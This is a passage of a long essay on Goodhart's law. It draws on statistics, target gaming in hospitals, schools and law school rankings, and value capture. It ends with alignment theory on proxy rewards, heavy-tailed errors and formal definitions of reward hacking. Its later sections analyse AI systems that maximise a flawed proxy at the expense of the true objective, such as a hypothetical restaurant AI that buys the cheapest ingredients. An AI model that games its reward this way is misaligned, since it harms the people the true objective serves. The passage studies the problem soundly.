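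The government decided not to build the dam, which *Lessons learned from a small native American community* (Espeland, 2002) calls a great political victory for the residents. The case is weaker evidence against a determinate V than it may seem, because the Yavapai had no doubt about their ranking. They put every plan that spared the land above every plan that flooded it. An economist could represent this by scoring all the flooding plans below all the others. That function would be determinate, but no amount of flood protection or money could make up for flooding the land. The refusal undermines the weighted sum, which is the form of many goals that people try to capture with a single score.

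A better reason to doubt that the bureau could have looked up V is that the objectives seem to have changed during the dispute. According to Espeland's *The Struggle for Water*, the dispute transformed the values of all three groups involved: the older engineers, the younger planners and the Yavapai. Residents of Fort McDowell came out of the dispute with a stronger sense of their own history and a clearer way of explaining it. Nobody had recorded their views in the same depth beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much their values changed and how much they became better at expressing them. If their values did change, an analyst trying to measure them would have been measuring something that the study was helping to form.

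### Agreeing first and measuring second

Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics and a statistician at France's national statistical institute, held that quantifying means first agreeing on a convention and then measuring. Under the usual international convention, people count as unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and have recently looked for it. Somebody who worked for one hour in the week of the survey counts as employed. Once a government has adopted that rule, its interviewers can apply it well or badly. If the government raised the minimum from one hour to ten, measured unemployment would immediately rise without any error having been corrected.

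Desrosières (2001), in *How Real Are Statistics?*, describes four attitudes that people take towards statistics, often mixing them without noticing.

| Attitude | What people take a figure to be | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metrological realism | An estimate of something that exists independently, like the height of a mountain | They repeat the observation and see whether the errors scatter normally |
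| Accounting pragmatism | An entry in a set of accounts that people use to make decisions | They see whether the books balance |
| Proof in use | Material from a database that supports an argument | They see whether the results are consistent and plausible |
| Constructivism | The result of a convention that people negotiated | They trace how people agreed on the definitions and codes |

A company that has lent money to a struggling customer must record a value for the loan in its accounts. That value depends on whether the customer will pay, so the company cannot measure it as a surveyor measures a mountain. Instead, the accountant makes a cautious guess that other people are prepared to rely on. In the 1950s and 1960s, French national accountants defended some rough estimates on similar grounds, arguing that a poor figure was better for policymaking than none. Statisticians trained in sampling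 found this unacceptable. Economists and others who work from finished databases often prefer not to know how the figures were made, since footnotes weaken an argument.

The equation "measure = goal + error" belongs to metrological realism. Campbell's equation for several indicators has this form, as does Manheim and Garrabrant's case of a proxy with random error added. Desrosières notes that saying statistics "approximate" reality reduces every problem to bias or measurement error. The equation applies only if a true amount exists, so it can't represent a disagreement about which convention to adopt.

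In the 1990s European statistical offices began to judge the accuracy and relevance of their figures separately. An office can accurately measure unemployment under the one-hour rule, which counts anyone who worked at least an hour that week as employed, while its users want to know how many people have too little work to live on. An error term can express how inaccurate the figure is, but not how far it is from what users need. The same distinction applies when AI developers write guidelines for labellers on which answers to prefer. Developers can count how often a labeller departs from the guidelines, but that count doesn't measure whether the guidelines describe good answers.

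Desrosières says that none of the four attitudes, realism included, is better than the others, because each suits a particular phase of a statistician's work. Constructivism becomes prominent during controversy, crisis or innovation, for example when officials have to decide whether a network of firms with no head office counts as one business. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers*, likewise describe the French school he helped to found as favouring neither realism nor constructivism. On this view, an alignment researcher may reasonably write U = V + error, but only after people have agreed on what V covers.

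Measurement can also reassure outsiders whether or not an organisation's work has improved, as the accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often inspect the organisation's own system of checks instead of its work, much as Strathern's assessors inspected procedures for teaching. The US Government Accountability Office's *Evaluations of Flood Risk Management Projects Could Benefit from Increased Transparency* (2019) examined eight of the Corps's flood studies and found that the Corps had followed a six-step planning process consistent with its guidance. A distrustful Congress has good reason to want that information, but a project can pass through all six steps and still be a waste of money.

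### Numbers that have to be right

If Congress had wanted only an impartial way to choose between levees and harbours, it could have held a fair lottery, which nobody could manipulate and which would have cost much less than studying a river basin. Congress asked for benefits and costs instead, presumably because members also wanted the projects they funded to have some connection to the floods they would prevent. Porter's account explains why members insisted on a fixed rule, but to explain why they chose this one, we have to suppose that the ratio stood, at least roughly, for something they cared about.

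Accountants make a similar distinction within a single balance sheet. Desrosières takes it from the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who wanted economic data to be as rigorous as the data of other sciences. A firm that reports cash it does not have, or goods that do not exist, is lying. A firm that reports a higher profit by assuming its machines will last a little longer than they probably will has made a judgement that may or may not prove right. Both entries depend partly on convention, since people had to invent balance sheets. But an auditor can count the cash, and no agreement between the firm and its investors can change how much there is. Hanoi's sewers likewise held a definite number of live rats, whatever anyone agreed.

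Numbers can also help people who have little power. Porter grants that rules restrain arbitrary power, and that an official who must follow a formula has less room to reward friends. Mennicken and Espeland give an early example from 70 BC, when Cicero prosecuted the Roman official Gaius Verres for corruption. Cicero asked his audience to bear with some tedious figures because they showed how much Verres had made from collecting taxes, though Cicero's own arithmetic was suspect. Desrosières (2014) observes that social critics often rely on statistics to make demands for equality and justice visible, but he thinks trust in such arguments has declined.

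The Orme Dam case also supports this point. Engineers using their professional judgement ignored the Yavapai for thirty years. The bureau first included them in its analysis because a new law required a documented comparison of plans, though the Yavapai objected to the form in which it represented them. Espeland's *Bureaucratizing Democracy, Democratizing Bureaucracy* finds that the push for rational decision models increased the number and range of groups that took part in the bureau's decisions, because the models had a place for their preferences.

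A number that restrains officials can fail even when the outcome is good. Suppose a Corps analyst secretly uses a discount rate of 3% where the rules require 7%, so that the hypothetical levee passes, and the levee later saves a town from a flood worse than anyone had predicted. The decision turned out well as judged by V, but the analyst broke the rule that let two members of Congress with opposed aims accept the same figures. If they find out, neither has a reason to accept the next ratio the Corps publishes.

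## What happens when a measure becomes a target, and how is the damage known?

The two members of Congress needed the Corps's ratio to choose between projects. Managers often go further and use numbers to pay, promote or shame the people whose work the numbers describe. In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller uses cases from business, medicine, education and government to argue that this often backfires. His cases show several ways targets can fail, but a collection of failures can't show how often they do. The target for hospital waiting times in England, one of the best-studied cases, largely achieved what the government wanted.

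### Muller on metric fixation

Muller attacks an outlook he calls metric fixation. People who hold it believe that standardised figures can and should replace judgement based on talent and experience, and that the best way to motivate people is to reward or punish them according to those figures, through bonuses or published rankings.

The harm Muller stresses most is gaming, which means raising a score in ways the measurer did not intend and would reject. For example, when surgeons' results are public, some surgeons refuse the patients who are most likely to do badly. Muller also describes harms that involve no trickery. Companies cut long-term research to improve the quarterly report. Staff spend hours compiling figures, and managers who discover gaming add rules that slow everybody down. New work suffers because setting a target requires specifying the goal in advance. The intelligence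 analysts who eventually located Osama bin Laden worked for years, and their measured productivity would have been zero until they succeeded. Muller also asks whether the culture of metrics has contributed to economic stagnation, though he does not estimate its effect.

Muller (2018) contrasts practitioners who use figures to improve their own work with outsiders who use figures to reward and punish them. He does not object to measurement itself. Surgeons who compare their results in private can learn from one another, and a police department can use crime reports to decide where to send its cars. In both cases, somebody who knows the work still has to judge what the figures mean.

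One of Muller's examples shows how hard it can be to establish that gaming occurred. In 2009 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began to publish the names of hospitals where unusually many patients returned within 30 days. It later fined such hospitals. According to strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, Muller reports that about half of the resulting fall in readmissions came from hospitals treating returning patients as outpatients.

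Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues tested whether relabelling explained the fall in readmissions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2016. For the conditions that carried penalties, readmissions fell from 21.5% of discharges in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Over the same years, returns for observation, in which a hospital keeps a patient without a formal admission, rose from 2.6% to 4.7%. That rise is a little over half the size of the fall, which is consistent with relabelling. But the hospitals with the largest falls in readmissions after the new rules did not have the largest rises in observation, so relabelling probably explains much less of the fall than the national totals suggest.

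### Law school rankings

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools since 1990. In *Engines of Anxiety*, the sociologists Espeland and Sauder used the rankings to study how a new measure changed the institutions it covered. They observed law schools and conducted more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators.

A 2007 article calls it reactivity when people alter their behaviour because somebody is measuring them. It identifies two mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. For many years, 40% of a law school's ranking score came from surveys that asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate the reputations of nearly 200 schools. Few respondents knew more than a handful of the schools well, so many relied on general impressions, including the previous ranking. A school that slipped by chance could then receive lower ratings,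 weaker applicants and fewer donations, until it really was weaker. This is the reverse of proxy failure, because the proxy became more accurate by changing the thing it measured.

The other mechanism is commensuration. Law schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research, corporate practice or service to a poor local community. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) summarises what the sociologists found after the magazine ranked them all on one list. A school that stuck to a mission the formula did not count fell in the ranking and soon lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions and concentrated on what the formula rewarded, above all the grades and admission-test scores of new students and the employment of graduates.

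Some schools also gamed the formula. When the magazine counted only full-time students' test scores, schools could keep their average high by admitting low-scoring applicants to part-time programmes. Careers staff told the sociologists that tracking down graduates' employment details took time they would otherwise have spent advising students.

Interviews are good evidence of how deans reasoned, but weaker evidence of what schools would have done without the rankings, since a dean may find it convenient to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. Espeland and Sauder partly addressed this by comparing law schools with business schools, which several publications ranked. Business school deans had more freedom because a school that did badly in one ranking could point to another. The interviews do not show that legal education got worse overall. To show that, the sociologists would have needed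 an agreed measure of its quality.

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come top every year, withdrew from the U.S. News rankings. Its dean, Heather Gerken, wrote in *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings* (2022) that the school had invested heavily in initiatives that made it better but lowered its scores. Harvard, Columbia and Stanford were among the schools that followed (IAALS, *Law Schools Pull Out of U.S. News Rankings*, 2022), and by February 2023 TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* counted 42 boycotting schools. Stanford's dean still wrote, in a statement quoted by Higher Ed Dive, that well-made rankings could be valuable to prospective students.

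The magazine kept ranking the boycotting schools, relying more on public data. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reported that it gave less weight to reputation and more to employment and passing the bar exam. It also began giving full weight to certain long-term fellowships that schools fund for their own graduates, a change many deans had wanted. A school with many such fellows could improve its employment figure without any graduate changing jobs.

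By 2026, employment and bar passage made up 58% of the formula, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Dethrones Yale as Top Law School* (2026), and Yale had fallen to second place. The American Bazaar explains that small changes in the data now produce larger jumps in rank because top schools have very similar results on both measures. Officials at U.S. News and Stanford told The Stanford Daily that the new order reflected narrow margins rather than any fundamental change in quality (*Stanford Law and GSB claim top spots in U.S. News rankings*, 2026). The new formula leaves less room for circular reputations, but applicants can easily read too much into the difference between first and second.

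### Waiting times in England and Scotland

English hospital targets are a harder test for Muller's argument, because they are an extreme case of outsiders using numbers to punish practitioners. From 2001 the government rated each National Health Service hospital trust from zero to three stars every year, largely on whether it had met waiting-time targets. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs. The government also cut the maximum permitted wait for a planned operation in steps, from 15 months in 2002 to six months at the end of 2005.

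Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes both the reported improvement in emergency waiting times and evidence that hospitals and ambulance services gamed their targets. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to an official figure of 5.3% by the spring of 2004. But some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patient entered the department, and patients' own reports were less favourable than hospital records. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In some services, many recorded times were just under eight minutes and far fewer were just over, a pattern that traffic would not easily explain.

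The most serious case was at Bristol Eye Hospital. The government had set targets for new patients but not for follow-up appointments, so the hospital postponed or cancelled about a thousand follow-ups a month. Its clinical director told a parliamentary committee that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could tell how much of the national improvement was genuine, because the government had no systematic way to check for gaming.

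Scotland provided a comparison. It had the same kind of health service but did not adopt England's combination of targets, publicity and threats to managers. Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), compared the share of patients on each country's waiting lists who had waited more than six, nine or twelve months. They estimated the effect of the English policy as

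(England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the share of patients waiting more than six months fell from 25% to 10% in England and from 20% to 17% in Scotland. England's fall of 15 points minus Scotland's fall of 3 gives an effect of 12 points. The subtraction removes anything that affected both countries equally, such as better surgical techniques, but not other changes that happened only in England.

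Propper and colleagues found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland whether they used published or unpublished data, though the size of the effect depended on the source. In a second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), they found no sign that English hospitals had neglected less closely monitored work, or that patients left hospital in worse health. Steven Kelman and John Friedman also looked for harmful side effects of the emergency-department target and found none.

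These results are consistent with the Bristol case, since 25 patients would barely affect national averages. They show that punishing people on the basis of a number can produce much of what the number is meant to measure. Propper and colleagues suggest that one reason was wide agreement that waits were too long. A shorter wait is also valuable to a patient in itself, whereas a higher test score matters mainly for what it is supposed to indicate.

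### Gains on one test and not another

Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, uses the term "score inflation" for gains on a test that exceed the gains in what pupils know. He and three colleagues demonstrated it in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), using data from a large, unnamed American school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. In the new test's first year, the average mathematics score of the district's eight- and nine-year-olds fell by about half a school year, then returned to its earlier level over the next three years.

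The researchers then gave the old test to a random sample of pupils. They scored about half a school year lower than pupils had four years earlier, when teachers were still preparing classes for that test. The simplest explanation is that part of each high score had come from familiarity with a particular test. When the district switched tests, teachers began preparing pupils for the new one instead.

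Kentucky introduced a state test in 1992, with cash rewards and penalties for schools based on the results. Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998) compared it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils that produces no scores for individual pupils or schools. They expressed the gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.76 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the original group to above about 78% of it.

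| Subject and period | Gain on Kentucky's test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
| Fourth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Kentucky's pupils improved somewhat in mathematics on NAEP but not at all in reading. Brian Jacob (2005) found a similar pattern in Chicago, where scores rose on the high-stakes test but did not rise as much on a low-stakes state test.

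NAEP scores can also show that a target improved learning. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Jacob studied the 2001 federal law that made every state hold schools accountable for test scores. Some states already had such a system, so the law should have changed less there. Dee and Jacob compared these states with the others and estimated that the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, but they found no improvement in reading. A researcher using only the states' own tests could not have separated the real gain in mathematics from score inflation.

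### Why trust the second measure?

The researchers in these studies all compared scores with other measures or expectations, not with the true objective itself. Koretz compared one test with another, Zuckerman's team compared readmissions with observation stays, and Bevan and Hood compared hospital records with patients' reports. AI researchers do much the same when they use a more trusted model in place of human judgement. Even the ambulance times, which came from a single record, looked suspicious only because they differed from the expected distribution of response times.

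Campbell's equation for several indicators, *x*ᵢ = *T* + *b*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ, makes it possible to say exactly what such a comparison establishes. Here *T* is what pupils really know. Averaged over many pupils, the random errors *e* roughly cancel. Writing Δ for the change over time and subtracting one test from the other leaves only the changes in the biases *b*:

Δ*x*₁ − Δ*x*₂ = Δ*b*₁ − Δ*b*₂

In Kentucky's fourth-grade mathematics, the difference is 0.61 − 0.17 = 0.44, so the state test's bias rose by 0.44 standard deviations relative to NAEP's. Because *T* cancels out, Koretz could find this without knowing how much mathematics the pupils knew. To attribute the whole gap to the state test, he has to assume that NAEP's bias stayed the same and that both tests measure the same *T*.

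The assumption about bias is justified mainly because nobody gained from raising the second score. No Kentucky teacher had a reason to prepare a class for NAEP. The unnamed district shows this especially well because the same test was first a target and then a check. Its scores were inflated while teachers prepared pupils for it, and researchers used it as their check after teachers had stopped. The test could serve this purpose even if its questions were no better than the new test's. It would become unreliable again if the district started rewarding teachers for their pupils' scores on it.

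Measures without stakes can also be wrong. Pupils may try less hard on a test that does not count, and patients may misremember how long they waited in an emergency department. But a constant error cancels out when researchers measure change over time. If pupils tried equally little on NAEP in 1992 and 1996, Kentucky's measured gain would still be about right.

The assumption that both tests measure the same thing is harder to defend. Suppose a mathematics course has ten topics, pupils start by knowing half of each, and the state test always covers the same four. Teachers concentrate on those four, so pupils' knowledge of them rises to 80% while their knowledge of the other six falls to 40%. The state score goes up by 30 points. A second test that covers all ten topics equally would give 56%, a gain of 6 points. If the six neglected topics count double, the result is 50%, which is no gain,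 and if they count triple, overall knowledge of mathematics has gone down.

All three calculations use the same facts about the pupils. The state score exaggerates the improvement in all three, but only some show any improvement at all. To settle whether the pupils improved, somebody has to decide how much each topic matters. Kentucky's officials had drawn on NAEP's framework when they designed their own test, which makes it less likely that the two tests were meant to measure different things. It also means that the overlap in the topics they emphasize reflects a shared choice.

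Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by choosing a second measure that almost everyone cares about more than the first. People who disagree about how to run hospitals can agree that the Bristol patients should not have lost their sight to improve a waiting-time figure. For law schools, nobody has found a second measure that both sides accept. Gerken relied on her own judgement that Yale's initiatives had improved the school, and she had an interest in defending them.

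Defenders of metrics can object that this is a general weakness of judgement. Muller acknowledges that people turned to metrics partly because they suspected professionals of prejudice, or of running public institutions for their own benefit. According to Higher Ed Dive, *U.S. News* claims to have widened the range of well-known law schools beyond an Ivy League club, though it concedes that a common set of data may miss what is individual about each school. Before the rankings, students could rely on a school's reputation among people they knew. That was also an imperfect proxy, and it was more useful to students who knew lawyers. A fair test of a metric therefore compares it with whatever people would otherwise use. Propper and colleagues made this comparison for England, using Scotland as the alternative. Muller seldom has such a comparison, so his cases are better evidence that targets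 can do harm than that organisations would do better without them.

### When people come to want the score

In the cases so far, people wanted one thing and were rewarded for another. Nguyen is concerned with people whose wants change. He describes a couple, John and Shelley, on a long holiday with a friend. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because their fitness trackers showed they had not reached their daily goal. He guesses they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

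Nguyen calls this value capture. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own circumstances. Using a number as a tool is not value capture. Nguyen might count steps for a few months, then drop the tracker if he feels no better, because he still judges the tracker by his fuller idea of health. Capture can also be hard to notice in oneself. An academic may go on saying that she cares about truth and understanding but judge each of her papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number has replaced only her way of telling whether she has succeeded.

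A person who games a measure still distinguishes the score from what they want. A dean who moves weak applicants into a part-time programme knows this has not improved the school, and would stop if the magazine changed its formula. A captured dean would see the higher rank itself as the improvement. Nguyen thinks law schools mostly faced perverse incentives, since administrators had to chase the rankings even if their values had not changed. He thinks many students were captured, because most of the students Espeland and Sauder studied seemed to care about rank directly.

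Outsiders have difficulty telling capture from a response to incentives. The columnist in Bloomberg Law's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026) recalls choosing, about 30 years ago, the highest-ranked school that admitted him. That could be capture, or a sensible response to employers who care about rank. Nguyen takes a clearer case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes a Human Development Index that ranks countries by quality of life, along with a long report on what the ranking leaves out. Governments largely ignored the report and cared intensely about their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. A government might still want the prestige, so even this case is not entirely free of incentives.

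Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but objects that proxies also have advantages, such as allowing people to decide when their real values are too complicated to measure. Nguyen grants much of this. He acknowledges that people buy fitness trackers because they want the extra motivation, and that a precise shared target may be worthwhile for vaccination or carbon emissions despite its drawbacks. His complaint is that a metric may not suit the person who adopts it. He was miserable when he tried to climb harder and harder rock faces on the standard difficulty scale, and happy once he began to look for elegant climbs instead. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that people find suitable values by trying them out and noticing whether they are interested or bored, a process they skip when they adopt an institution's metric unchanged.

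Institutions have good reason to keep their metrics rigid. Nguyen takes an example from Porter's history of quantification. People in England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support a family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only someone who knew the district could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but ten acres may feed one family well and leave another hungry. By the same reasoning, a metric that an institution can apply to everyone is unlikely to suit any particular person's life. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) develops the contrast with games, where players also pursue simple scores but can put them aside when the game ends.

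Value capture causes a problem for the standard picture of proxies, in which V stays fixed while U drifts away from it. Suppose an academic began her career wanting to understand something and, after ten years, wants citations. She is succeeding by her present values but has lost a great deal by her earlier ones. Anyone who wants to measure the divergence between U and V has to choose which set of values to call V. A student who went straight to the rankings before forming any view of what a legal education was for may not even have an earlier V to go back to.

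Nguyen avoids choosing between the two sets of values by looking at how the person's life goes. His second measure is boredom and dread, which nobody rewards people for feeling. But he observes that a captured person can be wholehearted, energetic and fully identified with their work. If the academic enjoys chasing citations, her feelings don't reveal the problem, and Nguyen needs another way to identify what she has lost.

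## How does alignment theory model the gap between proxy and true objective?

Alignment theorists avoid choosing between a person's earlier and present values by taking the true objective as a given function V. They then add a proxy U and a process that increases U, and prove what happens to V. In the weakest results, V rises more slowly than U. In stronger ones, V levels off or falls. In the strongest, however closely a proxy is required to match V, some proxy that meets the requirement is still ruinous to optimize.

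### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between U and V.

The regressional effect arises because anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for its errors. Suppose an applicant's test score U is the sum of true ability V and an error X that has nothing to do with ability. V and X both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean zero and the same variance. One applicant scores 10. Ability and error were equally likely to be large, so on average each accounts for half of the score, and the applicant's expected ability is 5. In general,

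E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the variance of the error were only a quarter of the variance of ability, the expected ability would be 8. Every inexact measure has this problem, but on its own it does little harm. An applicant who scores 20 has an expected ability of 10, so an employer should still hire the top scorer.

The extremal effect appears when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people first observed the relationship between the proxy and the objective. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An engineer who learned from ordinary weather how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from the strongest winds.

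The causal effect comes from the regulator's own actions. A company may use past wind speeds to decide where to build many windmills, then find that the windmills slow the wind.

The adversarial effect requires another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of people in colonial India breeding cobras to collect a bounty. They call the story "supposed", but Hanoi's rat farmers did much the same thing. The effect can also occur without a bounty, as when a supplier who knows how a buyer rates products offers only those that are both overrated and profitable to sell.

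### Errors with heavy tails

The regressional effect is mild because normal distributions have light tails, so probability falls very quickly as values become more extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential. If errors have heavier tails than the true value V, an extreme proxy value U usually comes from an extreme error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show how this can make selection harmful. If V ranges from 0 to 1 and the probability that the error exceeds *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^2.5, errors above *x* average 5*x*/3. Suppose only options with a U of at least 10 are kept. A perfect option, with V = 1, needs an error of at least 9 to qualify. Such errors average 15, so the perfect options that qualify have an average U of 16. A worthless option, with V = 0, needs an error of at least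 10, so the worthless options that qualify have a higher average U, 16.7.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further selection on the proxy U is useless, and strong when it is harmful. With errors like these, the average of the true objective V first rises as selection becomes stricter, then drops back to what a random choice would give. They estimate that if U and V have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The danger disappears if V has a heavier tail than the error, because an enormous U then usually reflects an enormous V.

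Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, β × D, protects V. Suppose that under the starting model the reward contains an error larger than *t* with probability 1/*t*². Training could change the model so that errors above one million occur once in 10,000 answers. This would add at least 100 to the average reward. Nearly all the answers would be the same as before, so D would be only about 0.002 and, provided V has light tails, average V would hardly change. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the answers get no better. If the probability of an error larger than *t* were e^(−*t*) instead, the same change would make D about 100, and the penalty would discourage it.

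Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises average V without limit if V is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of V. They also examined the scores that two open-source reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most of the evidence was consistent with light-tailed scores, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of V.

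The outcome can be much worse if the error is not independent of V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but has its heaviest tails where V is lowest. As selection on U becomes stricter, average V falls without limit.

In other cases it changes little. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let V and the error be normal but correlated. Write *a* for the variance of V, *b* for the variance of the error and *c* for their covariance. For very high U, the expected V is then U multiplied by

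(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, this fraction is 0.8 if the two are independent, about 0.71 if *c* = 1, and 1 if *c* = −1. As long as V varies more than the error, V keeps rising with U. The correlation between U and V among the selected options still falls to zero, because those options have almost the same U. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this a benign Goodhart's law. Someone who saw only the falling correlation might conclude that the proxy had failed.

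In another example, large errors occur mainly where the true objective V is small. Selecting for a high proxy score U then drives V to its minimum, and V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Whether optimisation does harm therefore depends on how errors relate to V as well as on how large they can get.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude from these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong Goodhart's law is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies. The second claim is well supported, since finding that point would require knowing the distribution of an error that nobody can observe. The first is weaker, because the theorems describe what happens under each kind of error but do not establish which kind is common.

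### Features that the proxy does not read

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) attributes the gap to features that the proxy omits, not to random error. The paper describes the world by *n* features, each with a lowest possible value. The true objective V depends on all of them and the proxy U on only some, and each increases with every feature it depends on. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine then moves the world towards the highest U possible within those limits.

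If the machine settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy U does not depend on will be at its minimum. If one of these features were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting U and spend the freed resources on a feature that U does depend on. This would raise U, so the state could not have been final. The argument uses only U and the limit on resources, and the true objective V is needed only to judge the final state as bad.

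Neth works through an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can go below zero. Let V = *x* + *y* and U = *x*, with the constraint

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The best feasible state has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, which gives a V of about 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), where V is 6. The machine may take any route, but a natural one is to use up the spare resources first and then give up beauty for happiness.

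| State | *x* (also U) | *y* | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All beauty given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

V rises and then falls, as in the standard picture. Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 to happiness, but the machine still does it because U gives beauty no weight. If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the machine ends at the same point, but V rises from 4 to about 4.25. Ignoring beauty is then better than doing nothing, though much worse than the best feasible state.

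Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that V can fall below any given level if some feature the proxy omits can go low enough. They assume, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world very bad. Neth objects that the result does not explain when proxies fail. The example meets the assumption, yet V rises from (2, 2) because beauty cannot go below zero. The assumption also excludes any V with a lower bound, although proxies can fail under such a V too.

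Neth's own condition is that some feature that the proxy does not measure is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. This requires only an ordering of states, not exact amounts of V. The condition holds at (3, 3), since no feasible state without beauty has a V above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Whether maximising a proxy does harm therefore depends partly on how good the starting state is.

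Adding the missing feature to the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that include every feature but weight them wrongly. It proves that maximizing such a proxy can lead to any state in which no feature can rise without another falling, however low V ranks that state. In Neth's example, U = *x* + 0.05*y* increases with beauty, but maximizing it still leads to the state with no beauty. The paper also imagines a restaurant whose AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The system buys the cheapest ingredients to serve as many meals as possible.

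Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people should keep changing the proxy. At each step, the machine would trade only between the feature that currently adds most to V per unit of resources and the one that adds least, leaving the others unchanged. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best state that the available resources allow. Neth replies that choosing these features requires people to measure every feature and its effect on V, and that anyone who could do so would have little need for a proxy.

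### Walls in the space of policies

Limits can also make V rise and then fall in reinforcement learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) represents each policy, a rule for choosing actions, as a point inside a many-sided solid. Training on U moves the policy in a straight line until it hits a wall, then along the wall in whatever direction still raises U. If U and V point in roughly the same direction, V rises along the first stretch, but moving along a wall can then lower it. In Neth's example, the limit on resources is the wall.

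Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with randomly generated pairs of rewards. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This counts against treating a fall in V as the default, although the share depends on which worlds and rewards they sampled. They also derived a rule for stopping training early enough to avoid the fall.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Instead of asking what one kind of training will do, one can ask whether any improvement in U could ever make V worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this question into a definition. Let J_U(π) and J_V(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under U and V. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

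J_U(π) < J_U(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no switch to a policy with a higher U can lower V.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward V is the number of clean rooms. If the proxy U rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on U than cleaning the other two rooms but lower on V (1 against 2). If U rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though U omits the kitchen, because switching from one set of rooms to another never raises U while lowering V.

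That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only one day in ten, scores higher on U than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.1 against 0), but much lower on V (0.1 against 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting attention to policies that already do well on U does not help.

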